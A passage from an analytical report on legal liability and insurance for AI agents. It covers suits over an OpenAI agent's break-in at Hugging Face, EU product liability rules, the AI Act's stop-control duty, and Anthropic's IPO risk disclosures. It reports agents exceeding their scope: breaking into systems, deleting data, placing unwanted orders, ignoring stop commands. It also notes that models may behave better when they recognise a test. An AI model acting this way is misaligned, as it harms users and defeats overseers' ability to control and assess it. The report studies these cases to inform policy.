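| State of California | OpenAI | Changed practices, penalties, surrender of profits | Stronger containment and oversight; accurate claims about both |
| Public Citizen and others | Five developers | A halt to the most advanced development | Probably nothing short of stopping |

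A judge is unlikely to halt an industry's research under a consumer protection law. If one did, a company whose agents never leave their scope would have to stop along with one whose agents often do. The threat of a halt therefore gives each company a reason to fight the suit or lobby against it, but hardly any reason to build a more obedient agent. Supporters of a halt could reply that every developer should stop, because none yet knows how to make the most advanced models safe.

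### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face has a claim that no one else has, because it owned the systems and can measure its losses. Section 502 would let it seek both damages and an injunction. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked for records and $100 million of computing.

Whitmer told WIRED that LASST acted because "the obvious potential plaintiff" had not, and attributed this to "structural reasons". One likely reason is that AI developers publish their models on Hugging Face's platform, so Hugging Face has little to gain from a long fight with one of the largest of them. Another is that OpenAI's lawyers could use a lawsuit to demand Hugging Face's security records and argue that its defences were weak. Section 1714.46 expressly allows that argument, which could reduce the damages and embarrass Hugging Face in front of its customers.

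The money may not have justified a suit either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spent $5 million on investigation and repairs and has an even chance of recovering it after three years. At a 10% discount rate, that chance is worth about $1.9 million today, less than the $2 million it might pay its lawyers. If winning also let it recover those fees, as section 502 permits, suing would be worth about $600,000. A request for $100 million of computing is a much better opening bid than a suit, and the other side can agree to it without admitting fault.

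A bargain like this can deter. If OpenAI paid close to $100 million, that would be far more than the state could collect for 80 violations. But the amount would depend on what Hugging Face could threaten and how much OpenAI wanted to end the dispute. A small business with the same loss could not have asked for that much. A private bargain also leaves no ruling for the next victim to cite, and the public may never see the records that Hugging Face receives.

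Amazon made the opposite choice and sued Perplexity, although it had lost little more than staff time. It had advertising revenue to protect and a competitor to slow down. Whether a victim sues depends heavily on its business relationship with the defendant, and that relationship has little to do with how dangerous the agent was. The enforcement probability in the formula for what a company expects to pay can therefore be low even when the victim is sophisticated, knows who did it and has suffered a large loss.

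For most incidents it will be lower still. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents. Many of them probably hurt nobody. When an agent did cause harm, the victim may not know, and a foreign government whose health database an agent entered may prefer to complain through diplomatic channels than go to court in San Francisco.

Nonprofits and attorneys general can sue when victims don't, but neither fully replaces a victim's suit. LASST can't recover Hugging Face's losses, and it could lose its case over staff hours before a judge considers what OpenAI did. Bonta can issue subpoenas and seek penalties, and he sued about four months after the break-in, whereas the Benavides family sued two years after the crash. But an attorney general pursues only a few of the many possible cases, and chooses them partly for political reasons. A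 developer can therefore expect one to act on a break-in that makes headlines around the world, but not on an unwanted $31 grocery order.

### Using a company's own reports against it

Most of what LASST knows about the break-in comes from OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny, much of the group's account draws on OpenAI's technical report and METR's independent one, both released on August 26. Bonta uses OpenAI's later publications and quotes a warning from its current and former employees, and Public Citizen uses executives' warnings. This invites the objection that companies will learn from the lawsuits to keep quiet, and other developers will then repeat mistakes they could otherwise have read about.

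This argument has some merit. Suppose an incident would cost a company $1 million if it were held liable, and publishing the facts raises the chance of that from 20% to 80%. Publishing then adds $600,000 to the company's expected costs, which its lawyers would notice. If Bonta's account of the redacted subpoena responses is right, OpenAI's lawyers may already have withheld information for this reason, though companies under investigation commonly guard their documents whether or not they have published anything.

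The timing of OpenAI's publications is evidence against the objection, because the threat of liability did not stop them. OpenAI released its August report when a lawsuit was already an obvious risk. It reported another problem with its internal agents in early October, days after LASST sued, and published unflattering research about a month later. Boone reports that Bonta then used both against OpenAI. The next general counsel may be more wary of publishing as a result, so a few months of continued openness can't settle the matter.

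OpenAI also couldn't have kept the July attack fully secret, because Hugging Face already knew about it. A company in that position can give its own account or leave the victim to give one. The objection is stronger for incidents that no outsider has noticed, which may include most of the alleged 80. Silence also does the most harm in those cases, because the people affected can't protect themselves.

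Medicine offers some evidence that candour can reduce lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that the monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of that period, so the programme may not account for the whole drop. Because the hospitals also offered money, a developer that publishes a report without compensating its victims shouldn't expect the same result.

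Banning plaintiffs from citing a company's reports would go too far, because a developer could then protect any embarrassing fact by publishing it. Other fields have narrower protections. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the report involves an accident or a crime. Federal law shields hospitals' internal safety analyses from use in court but does not shield the patient's medical record. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of why an agent escaped while still giving the people it harmed access to the logs of what it did.

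The other approach is to make companies pay more for hiding incidents. In the example, a hidden incident has a one in five chance of coming to light and costing the company $1 million. If the company had to pay $4 million for an incident it had concealed, hiding it would cost $800,000 on average, the same as publishing it, and the company would have no reason to prefer secrecy. This applies Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier to concealment. It requires a clear duty to report, so that a court can tell concealment from ordinary silence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers to report some incidents to the state, but as enacted, its category for loss of control covers only cases that cause death or injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused neither.

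## The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It requires member states to make manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if the manufacturers took reasonable care. A person harmed by a defective AI product doesn't have to prove what the company knew or should have expected, while California's case against OpenAI depends heavily on such proof. The directive also counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online, so a European developer can't argue, as an American one can, that standalone software is a service.

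The new rules apply to products first supplied in the EU after December 8, 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from December 9. Older products stay under the old rules, but an update that substantially changes a product makes it count as a new one. An agent launched in 2025 could therefore come under the directive once its developer gives it a much more powerful model.

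### Who is liable

The manufacturer is whoever develops a product or puts its own name on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this includes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand. If that company built the agent on someone else's model, the model is almost certainly a component, and its maker is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The model maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design. If both are liable, the victim can recover full compensation from either.

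If an agent's manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor, and sometimes an online marketplace, becomes liable if it can't name a responsible company within a month of the victim's request, which gives sellers a reason to know whose software they are selling.

A business that only uses an agent is not on the directive's list of liable parties. But if it puts its own name on a supplier's agent, it probably counts as the manufacturer, so whether passengers can claim from an airline could depend on whether the airline branded the agent as its own. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for the software's defects.

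No contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the directive. A cap of six months' fees, like the one in Cursor's terms, would not bind a consumer with a valid claim. The manufacturer also can't reduce its payment by blaming a third party, although the victim's own carelessness can reduce it. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the Benavides family and Dillon Angulo all of their compensation rather than a third, and would have had to pursue the driver for his share. But the directive provides only for compensation, so it has no equivalent of the $200 million in punitive damages.

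### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, how it interacts with other products, and how any ability to learn after release affects it.

The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose and guide courts in interpreting it, address two defences that developers have used or might use. The first is that nobody expected the product to act as it did. Under the recitals, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should still be liable if that behaviour hurts someone. The English taskforce, by contrast, would leave room for a defence that an AI's acts were unforeseeable. The second defence relies on disclaimers, but warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also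 includes a user's lapse of concentration, so a developer would struggle to blame users who approve every request out of habit.

An agent can make a mistake without being defective. An agent that misplaces one file in a million may be as safe as the public can expect, though no court has yet decided what the public can expect of an agent. A competitor's better product does not by itself prove a defect.

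The test also avoids negligence law's bias toward precautions that courts can see. The court examines how safe the product is, so training a model to stay in scope can reduce its developer's liability even if the training leaves little evidence.

### When a developer doesn't fix a known problem

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The directive keeps this defence except for defects that come from software, updates or a lack of updates needed for safety, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can change the agent at any time, so it keeps control until it shuts the agent down.

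For example, a developer might start selling a file-organising agent in January 2027. In March, users report that it sometimes deletes files outside the folder they assigned to it. The developer does nothing, and in June the agent deletes another customer's files. The developer can't rely on how safe the agent seemed in January, because the court can take into account that the product has never left the developer's control, and by June people could reasonably expect a fix.

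The developer could also argue that the most advanced scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect, which would excuse a manufacturer. But that knowledge includes anything that became available while the product was under the manufacturer's control, and the March reports had already revealed the problem. Some countries exclude this defence altogether. Finland will continue to do so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

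A faulty or missing stop function could be a defect for similar reasons. If an agent carries on after its user presses stop, a court could easily call that a malfunction. If the agent has no stop control, the claimant has to argue that people are entitled to expect one, which becomes easier as other developers include stop controls and as more agents run out of control. The claimant must also show that the missing control caused the loss. If an agent deleted everything in nine seconds, a stop button probably wouldn't have prevented it.

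A developer could point out that the recital on missing updates is mainly about cybersecurity weaknesses, although the article itself refers to safety in general. The directive also does not require anyone to supply updates. It makes a manufacturer pay for the harm if it leaves a product unsafe, and a manufacturer may decide that paying is cheaper than supplying updates.

### Evidence and time limits

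Someone who sues over an AI agent usually can't see its logs, its test results or earlier complaints to the developer. Under the directive, a claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and courts can protect trade secrets, but they can also require the defendant to compile the evidence in an understandable form. The law firm Reed Smith warns companies that communications with their in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states. Courts there could therefore order a company to disclose an in-house lawyer's memo about an agent that often ignores instructions.

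The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume some of this in certain situations.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The developer withholds the agent's logs |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The agent lacks a stop function that the law requires |
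| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | An agent told to sort photographs deletes them |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | An agent known to delete files outside its folder has deleted some |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Proof would require explaining how the model works inside |

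The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last is the most useful against AI developers, because the claimant doesn't have to explain the AI system or how its features make the case hard to prove. Some of the lawyers in Singapore thought it nearly impossible to prove that better training would have prevented a hack. A European claimant with a covered loss could instead show that a defect probably caused it. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make this presumption even easier to get, though Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this.

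A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, so the period may never expire for a developer that keeps making such changes to its agent.

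### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by December 9, 2026. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had done so: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had draft laws, and it found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October and that it applies from December 9. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had consulted on a draft, but five days before the deadline the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

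These delays matter because an individual generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. A victim may also be able to sue a government that missed the deadline, but that doesn't make the developer more careful.

### Lost photographs and unwanted oak

Two hypothetical cases show where the directive's protection ends. In the first, Elena asks her assistant agent to remove duplicates from 15 years of family photographs, and it deletes the originals as well.

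Elena probably has a claim. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction of data that they don't use professionally. She had used the agent in an ordinary way, so she could argue that the deletion was an obvious malfunction and have the court presume a defect. If she had sold a few of the pictures as a part-time photographer, the directive wouldn't cover those files, because it excludes data used even partly for work. It excludes physical property only if it is used exclusively for work.

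Elena's compensation might be small. If she can restore the photographs from a backup at no cost, she has suffered no material loss. If a specialist recovers them for €800, she can claim the full amount because, as Januschewsky notes, the new rules no longer deduct the first €500 of property damage. If the photographs are gone forever, the developer could owe her even less than the cost of recovering them, because they have almost no market value and whether she can claim for her distress depends on national law.

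The other agent buys supplies for a furniture workshop with three employees. It orders €18,000 worth of oak that nobody asked for, and the supplier won't take it back. The workshop can't claim under the directive because it is a company. If its owner traded as an individual, the claim would still fail, because the directive does not cover pure economic loss. If the agent had wiped the workshop's customer records instead, the owner's claim would also fail, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

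The workshop can only claim under its contract, which may cap the developer's liability, or sue for fault under national law. A consumer whose agent wastes money is not much better off. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses. The directive doesn't shift those losses to the agent's developer.

### How much harm falls outside

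Nobody appears to have measured how much of the harm from AI agents the directive covers, but the best-known incidents suggest that it leaves out most of the harm from software agents.

| Incident | Main harm | Type of harm covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's grocery order | Money | No |
| Australian fitness class | A lost place | No |
| Deletions at Replit and PocketOS | Business data | No |
| Davos sponsorship | Money | No |
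| Break-in at Hugging Face | A company's systems and staff time | No |
| Published attack on a software maintainer | Reputation | Only if it caused a recognised psychological injury |
| Dissertation that Cursor deleted | A student's files | Possibly |

Journalists and founders publicised these cases because they were striking, so they are not a representative sample. Consumers who lose a folder of private files rarely make the news. The share not covered would also be much smaller for cars and robots, whose failures mostly injure people or damage property.

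Lawmakers excluded professional data because they feared too many lawsuits. Businesses can also bargain with their suppliers in a way that Elena can't. But the exclusions affect which safeguards a developer will buy. Suppose an agent causes €1 million of harm a year in the EU, and only €100,000 of it is destroyed private data. Training the agent to ask before leaving its scope would cost €300,000 a year and prevent nearly all of the harm. The developer faces at most €100,000 of liability under the directive, so the directive alone doesn't make the training worthwhile. Letting consumers recover deleted files for 30 days might cost €20,000, so the developer would pay for that. Elena would get her photographs back, but this safeguard wouldn't make the agent any less likely to order the oak.

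The directive also mostly doesn't cover accidents during testing, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the EU market or into service there. OpenAI, for example, was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of those the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It would have applied to claims under national laws that require fault. Both companies and individuals could have used it, for any kind of loss that national law compensates.

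The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have made causation easier to prove. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI did, a court could have presumed a causal link between the two. For AI that was not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

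The proposal would have helped the workshop modestly. The owner would still have had to show that the developer was at fault, for example for leaving out a safeguard the law required, but might not have had to prove why the agent chose to buy oak that night. The proposal would not have made courts compensate pure economic loss where national law does not allow it, and it would not have overridden a liability cap between two businesses.

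Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In its work programme for that year, the Commission also explained that it foresaw no agreement on the text.

The argument resumed in October 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. In the European Parliament, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. Stanciuc adds that van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, the stage at which the break-in happened. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models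 can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already gives Europe a full set of rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

If an AI product burns down a house, the Product Liability Directive already treats its maker like the maker of a charger, which weakens the comparison between the two. The Directive leaves out lost money and business data, but a charger's maker would not be strictly liable for those either. Van Sparrentak's case is stronger on testing, because a company can cause harm long before it sells anything. The problem with Kokalari and Virkkunen's argument is that the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives victims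 no claim for damages, and a fine does not compensate anyone. The threat of a fine could still make developers more careful, including about harm too small or too scattered for victims to sue over.

### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

The AI Act can help a victim indirectly, because a court may treat a breach of it as evidence of fault. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding its output and halting it safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires businesses that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties come close to a legal requirement that high-risk systems be interruptible.

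National law determines what a victim can recover for a breach. In Germany, someone who carelessly breaks a law meant to protect others must compensate the people it protects. This can include pure economic loss, which German negligence law otherwise mostly excludes. A German court would first have to decide whether Article 14 is meant to protect individuals against the kind of loss the claimant suffered. In France, breaking a statutory duty ordinarily counts as fault, and there is no general bar on recovering pure economic loss. In both countries, the claimant would also have to show that the missing oversight caused the loss, without the presumption that the withdrawn directive would have provided.

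A breach could also help someone in Elena's position, because a product is presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. But an agent that sorts photographs is not normally high-risk under the Act. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, so the category would cover many agents that reject job applicants but few that shop, book travel or write code.

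The oversight duties have not taken effect yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an "omnibus" package of amendments delayed a core part of the Act. Later that month, Axios described the rules for high-risk systems as still ahead. The Commission had proposed that the rules apply by December 2, 2027 at the latest for high-risk uses such as hiring, and by August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

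The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later and has since asked developers about their safety practices.

Until the oversight duties apply, a claimant can't base a case on their breach. A court could still consider Article 14 when deciding what a careful developer would have done, because the EU published its requirement for a stop control in 2024 and developers have had years to build one.

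## Insurance and securities disclosure

A lawsuit over an agent that went out of scope might cost a company money in five years or never, but an insurance premium is due this year. An insurer that charges careless companies more can therefore give them a reason to add a stop control before anyone sues. But insurance also gives companies less reason to prevent accidents, because the insurer pays for them. Which effect is stronger depends on what the insurer can check.

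### What a premium can do

An insurer sets a premium by estimating the claims it will pay and adding its expenses and profit. It can also attach conditions to the policy, such as human approval of large payments, and audit the company to check that it meets them. It can exclude some losses from coverage.

Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, so insurance gives companies little reason to prevent harm to victims who never sue. The confirmation step in the booking example costs $120,000 a year and cuts yearly harm from $200,000 to $20,000. If victims collect for only a quarter of that harm, an insurer expects to pay $50,000 a year without the step and $5,000 with it. Even if the insurer adds 30% for expenses and profit, the step lowers the premium by only $58,500, less than half of what it costs.

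Insurance can help when companies don't know how to prevent accidents or couldn't pay for the harm they cause. An insurer with hundreds of customers sees more accidents than any one of them does, so it can learn which safeguards work. A start-up might ignore the risk of a judgment it could never pay, but its premium reflects expected losses up to the policy's limit. Such a company has little reason to buy insurance for its own protection, though large customers often require their suppliers to have it.

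### When cover makes a company less careful

Moral hazard is economists' term for the tendency of insured people and firms to take less care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 4% chance each year of a $1 million judgment over its agent's actions. A stop control, with someone watching the agent, costs $15,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. The table leaves out the insurer's expenses and profit.

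| Arrangement | Yearly cost without the control | Yearly cost with the control | Does the control pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $40,000 | $25,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, fixed premium of $40,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 | No |
| Full cover, premium falls to $10,000 with the control | $40,000 | $25,000 | Yes |
| Company pays the first $200,000 of a loss, fixed premium of $32,000 | $40,000 | $49,000 | No |

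A fixed premium removes the company's financial reason to buy the control. A deductible, the part of each loss that the insurer doesn't cover, restores some of that reason, but here it would have to exceed $500,000 before the control saved the company money. A premium discount works better if the insurer can tell whether the control is on and someone is watching.

Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found evidence of moral hazard in car insurance, using data on traffic deaths in American states from 1970 to 1998. They found that insurance led to more deaths, and that no-fault laws, which reduce drivers' liability for accidents, raised deaths by about 6%. The second finding is also evidence that liability makes people more careful. A company could respond to liability more strongly than drivers do, because it has only money at stake, while drivers already have to protect their own lives.

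Insurers do not always charge less to customers with better safeguards. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) examined more than 200 cyber insurance policies filed with American state regulators. Some insurers adjusted their prices for a customer's security controls, but many used simple formulas based on factors such as revenue. An insurer that priced agent cover by revenue alone would charge two companies with the same revenue the same premium, even if only one could stop its agents.

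Haykel discusses a different reward for audits, which is immunity from liability for companies that accept outside auditing and disclose their practices. Immunity creates its own moral hazard. If the audit misses something, the victims bear the loss unless another fund compensates them, whereas an insurer that gives a discount still has money at stake.

### The exclusions of 2026

Many companies may already have cover for AI accidents under policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and they usually haven't charged for it. Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a report that puts more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks in this category. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said that customers had already suffered losses linked to AI.

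In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made available three exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover ordinary accidents. As Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains, the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for injury and damage from a company's products and completed work.

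ISO's definition of generative AI covers any model that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", including code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by the insurance agents' association Big “I”. Almost every agent built on a language model would meet this definition.

For software agents, though, these exclusions remove less coverage than they seem to. Wasted money is not property damage, and ISO's standard policy does not count electronic data as tangible property. A general liability policy would probably not have covered the deletion at PocketOS or the eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought, even without the exclusions. The exclusions matter more for robots, medical advice and defamation, such as the attack that an agent published on a software maintainer.

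The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with what it calls an absolute AI exclusion. It applies to errors and omissions policies, which cover clients' financial losses from a company's professional mistakes, and to policies that protect directors and officers. It excludes claims over a company's use or development of AI, its failure to spot AI content from someone else, and its internal policies on AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusions.

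| Policy | What it normally covers | Agent accident it might cover | What insurers have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, defamation | A household robot injures a visitor | Optional ISO exclusions since January 2026 |
| Errors and omissions | Clients' financial losses from professional mistakes | A travel firm's agent cancels a client's booking | Berkley's absolute exclusion |
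| Directors and officers | Claims against a company's leaders | Investors sue over false claims about an agent's safety | Berkley's absolute exclusion |
| Cyber | Hacking, outages, data recovery | An agent exposes customers' data | Mostly clarified wording; some discussion of exclusions |

Nobody yet knows how many companies have lost cover. An ISO exclusion applies only if an insurer adds it to a policy, usually at renewal. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had done so. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers may cover AI for an extra premium instead. The law firm Fenwick finds exclusions more common than new cover. It compares AI with cyber risk, which insurers first covered without mentioning it in their policies, then excluded, and finally covered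 under separate policies. Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor and an adviser to the insurer Relm, told Douglas that she doubts AI will follow that path, because businesses use it for almost everything.

Under an insurance exclusion, a company owes its victims the same amount but must pay it with its own money. This removes moral hazard and gives a firm with substantial assets more reason to restrict its agents, but a small firm may go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. An exclusion also treats careful and careless firms alike, whereas a policy condition requiring approval for every deletion would reward a specific safeguard.

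### When an agent has permission to be there

Cyber policies are more likely to cover a deleted database. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers are mostly explaining how their existing wording applies to AI rather than excluding AI. QBE says its cyber policies still cover a conventional cyber incident that AI triggers.

Most of these policies require a security event, such as an intruder using a stolen password, but an agent can cause a loss with access that its deployer gave it. For example, a company might let an agent into its network to fix security holes, and the agent might instead exploit one and expose customers' data. Karthik Ramakrishnan, the chief executive of the AI insurer Armilla, considers cases harder when they involve no conventional attacker or misused password.

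The gap in coverage falls where staying in scope matters most. If a thief takes over an agent, the policy probably pays. If the agent uses its own login to do something its deployer never wanted, the insurer can argue that no security event occurred. Some insurers may also decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. A deployer that understood this would have a reason to give its agent a login with fewer permissions, but most will probably learn of the gap only when they claim.

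### Cover for agents and what its sellers test

Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell policies specifically for AI risks such as false outputs and models that perform worse than expected. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Armilla assesses a model before covering it, and that the policy can pay if the model's performance falls, for example from 95% correct answers to 85%.

Cover of that kind suits a chatbot better than an agent. If a booking agent goes outside its scope 50 times a year from its first day, as the assessment predicted, its performance has not deteriorated, so a policy against deterioration might pay nothing. The assessment could still be useful if the deployer learns from it to expect those 50 incidents.

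The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, sells insurance for AI agents based on certification. Its standard, AIUC-1, published in 2025, requires restrictions on the tools an agent can use, safeguards against unauthorised actions, logs, human review of risky outputs and a way for people to intervene. Testers try to make the agent misbehave, and repeat the tests every few months. The start-up has advertised coverage limits of up to $50 million and says that companies with safer agents pay less. These are a seller's claims, and insurers generally price such policies customer by customer, so an outsider can't easily tell how much money a working stop control saves. A company that both certifies agents and sells the insurance also has a reason to pass them, unless it bears some of the losses when they fail.

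Negligence law favors precautions that leave a record, and certifying agents before an accident could correct that bias. A tester can measure deference directly by giving an agent thousands of tasks that each include a tempting way to exceed its scope, and telling it to stop partway through some of them. If an insurer lowered the premium for good results, a company could have a financial reason both to train the model to defer and to restrict its access.

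Showing that an agent rarely fails would take many tests. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. With the confirmation step, the booking agent strays in five of its 100,000 tasks. To establish a rate that low, a tester would need about 60,000 tests without a failure, and might have to repeat them after an update to the model.

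The tests must also resemble real work, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic has warned investors that models' awareness of being monitored makes their safety harder to assess, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Permission limits are easier to certify, because a tester who confirms that a login cannot delete anything does not need to predict what the model will try to do.

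### Why the largest developers are hard to insure

Insurance works best when accidents are independent. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million, and if the accidents are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $20 million. But if all 1,000 use the same model and one flaw in it would cause all the losses at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The expected payout is still $10 million, but few insurers could survive a $1 billion loss.

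Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon makes this point in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, and adds that the industry does not yet have enough capacity to cover model providers. OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to people familiar with its policy, though another person said the figure was much lower. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many companies.

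Anthropic told investors that its insurance might not provide "sufficient coverage" for harm from an AI incident, Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Insurers may lack both the expertise and the capacity to cover such losses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

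Large developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have limited cover and bear most of their own risk, so moral hazard should be a smaller problem for them than for their customers. They also get less guidance from insurers. An insurer with $300 million at stake will care a great deal about the first $300 million of a loss, but its premium will not reflect the billions beyond that. If the loss also exceeds the developer's assets, neither the insurer nor the developer has a financial reason to prevent the excess.

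*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims and that its insurance did not cover the full cost. This is the largest payment that insurance has already failed to cover in full, though it did not involve agents. Copyright law sets minimum damages for each registered work, and a class action combined the claims of authors who could not have afforded to sue alone. Someone whose booking was cancelled by an agent usually has neither advantage. The settlement is evidence that liability can cost an AI developer a great deal when the law makes small claims easy to add up.

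### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed its legal risks from agents in the prospectus for its initial public offering. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes a version that the news agency saw in September. Customers and users might bring claims over what rogue agents do, and the law that would apply is uncertain. Anthropic's agents can have deep access to a customer's systems and run for days at a time, which the company wrote "could increase the potential for harm".

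The company also warned that the liability caps in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims, as Free Press Journal reports in *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The concern is realistic because the caps do not bind people outside the contract, and EU law overrides them for some consumer claims. The filing listed other unsettled questions, including whether an agent's act counts as a product or a service, and when it legally binds whoever deployed the agent.

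Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public filing of October 26 warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". A serious accident with any developer's frontier model could damage the whole industry, including Anthropic, even if its own models were not involved. A careful developer can therefore be harmed by a competitor's carelessness. This gives it a reason to support rules that bind every developer, but it cannot protect itself from this harm by improving its own agents.

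Two other statements in the filing concern the incentive to spend on safety. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warned that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, and The Straits Times reports that the company called the returns on its safety investments unclear. If liability reliably made companies pay for the harm their agents cause, part of the return would be clearer, because testing would save them money in court. The filing is weak evidence on this, since companies routinely tell investors that any large expense may not pay off.

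Other companies publish similar warnings in less detail. Microsoft, for example, warned in its 2024 annual report that problems in developing and using AI could harm its reputation or expose it to liability. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023.

### What a warning proves

American law gives a company selling shares strong reasons to mention everything that might go wrong, since an extra page of warnings costs almost nothing compared with the potential liability. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration documents contained an important false statement or left out something needed to make them accurate. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake. Federal law gives many companies' forecasts special protection,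 but not in an IPO.

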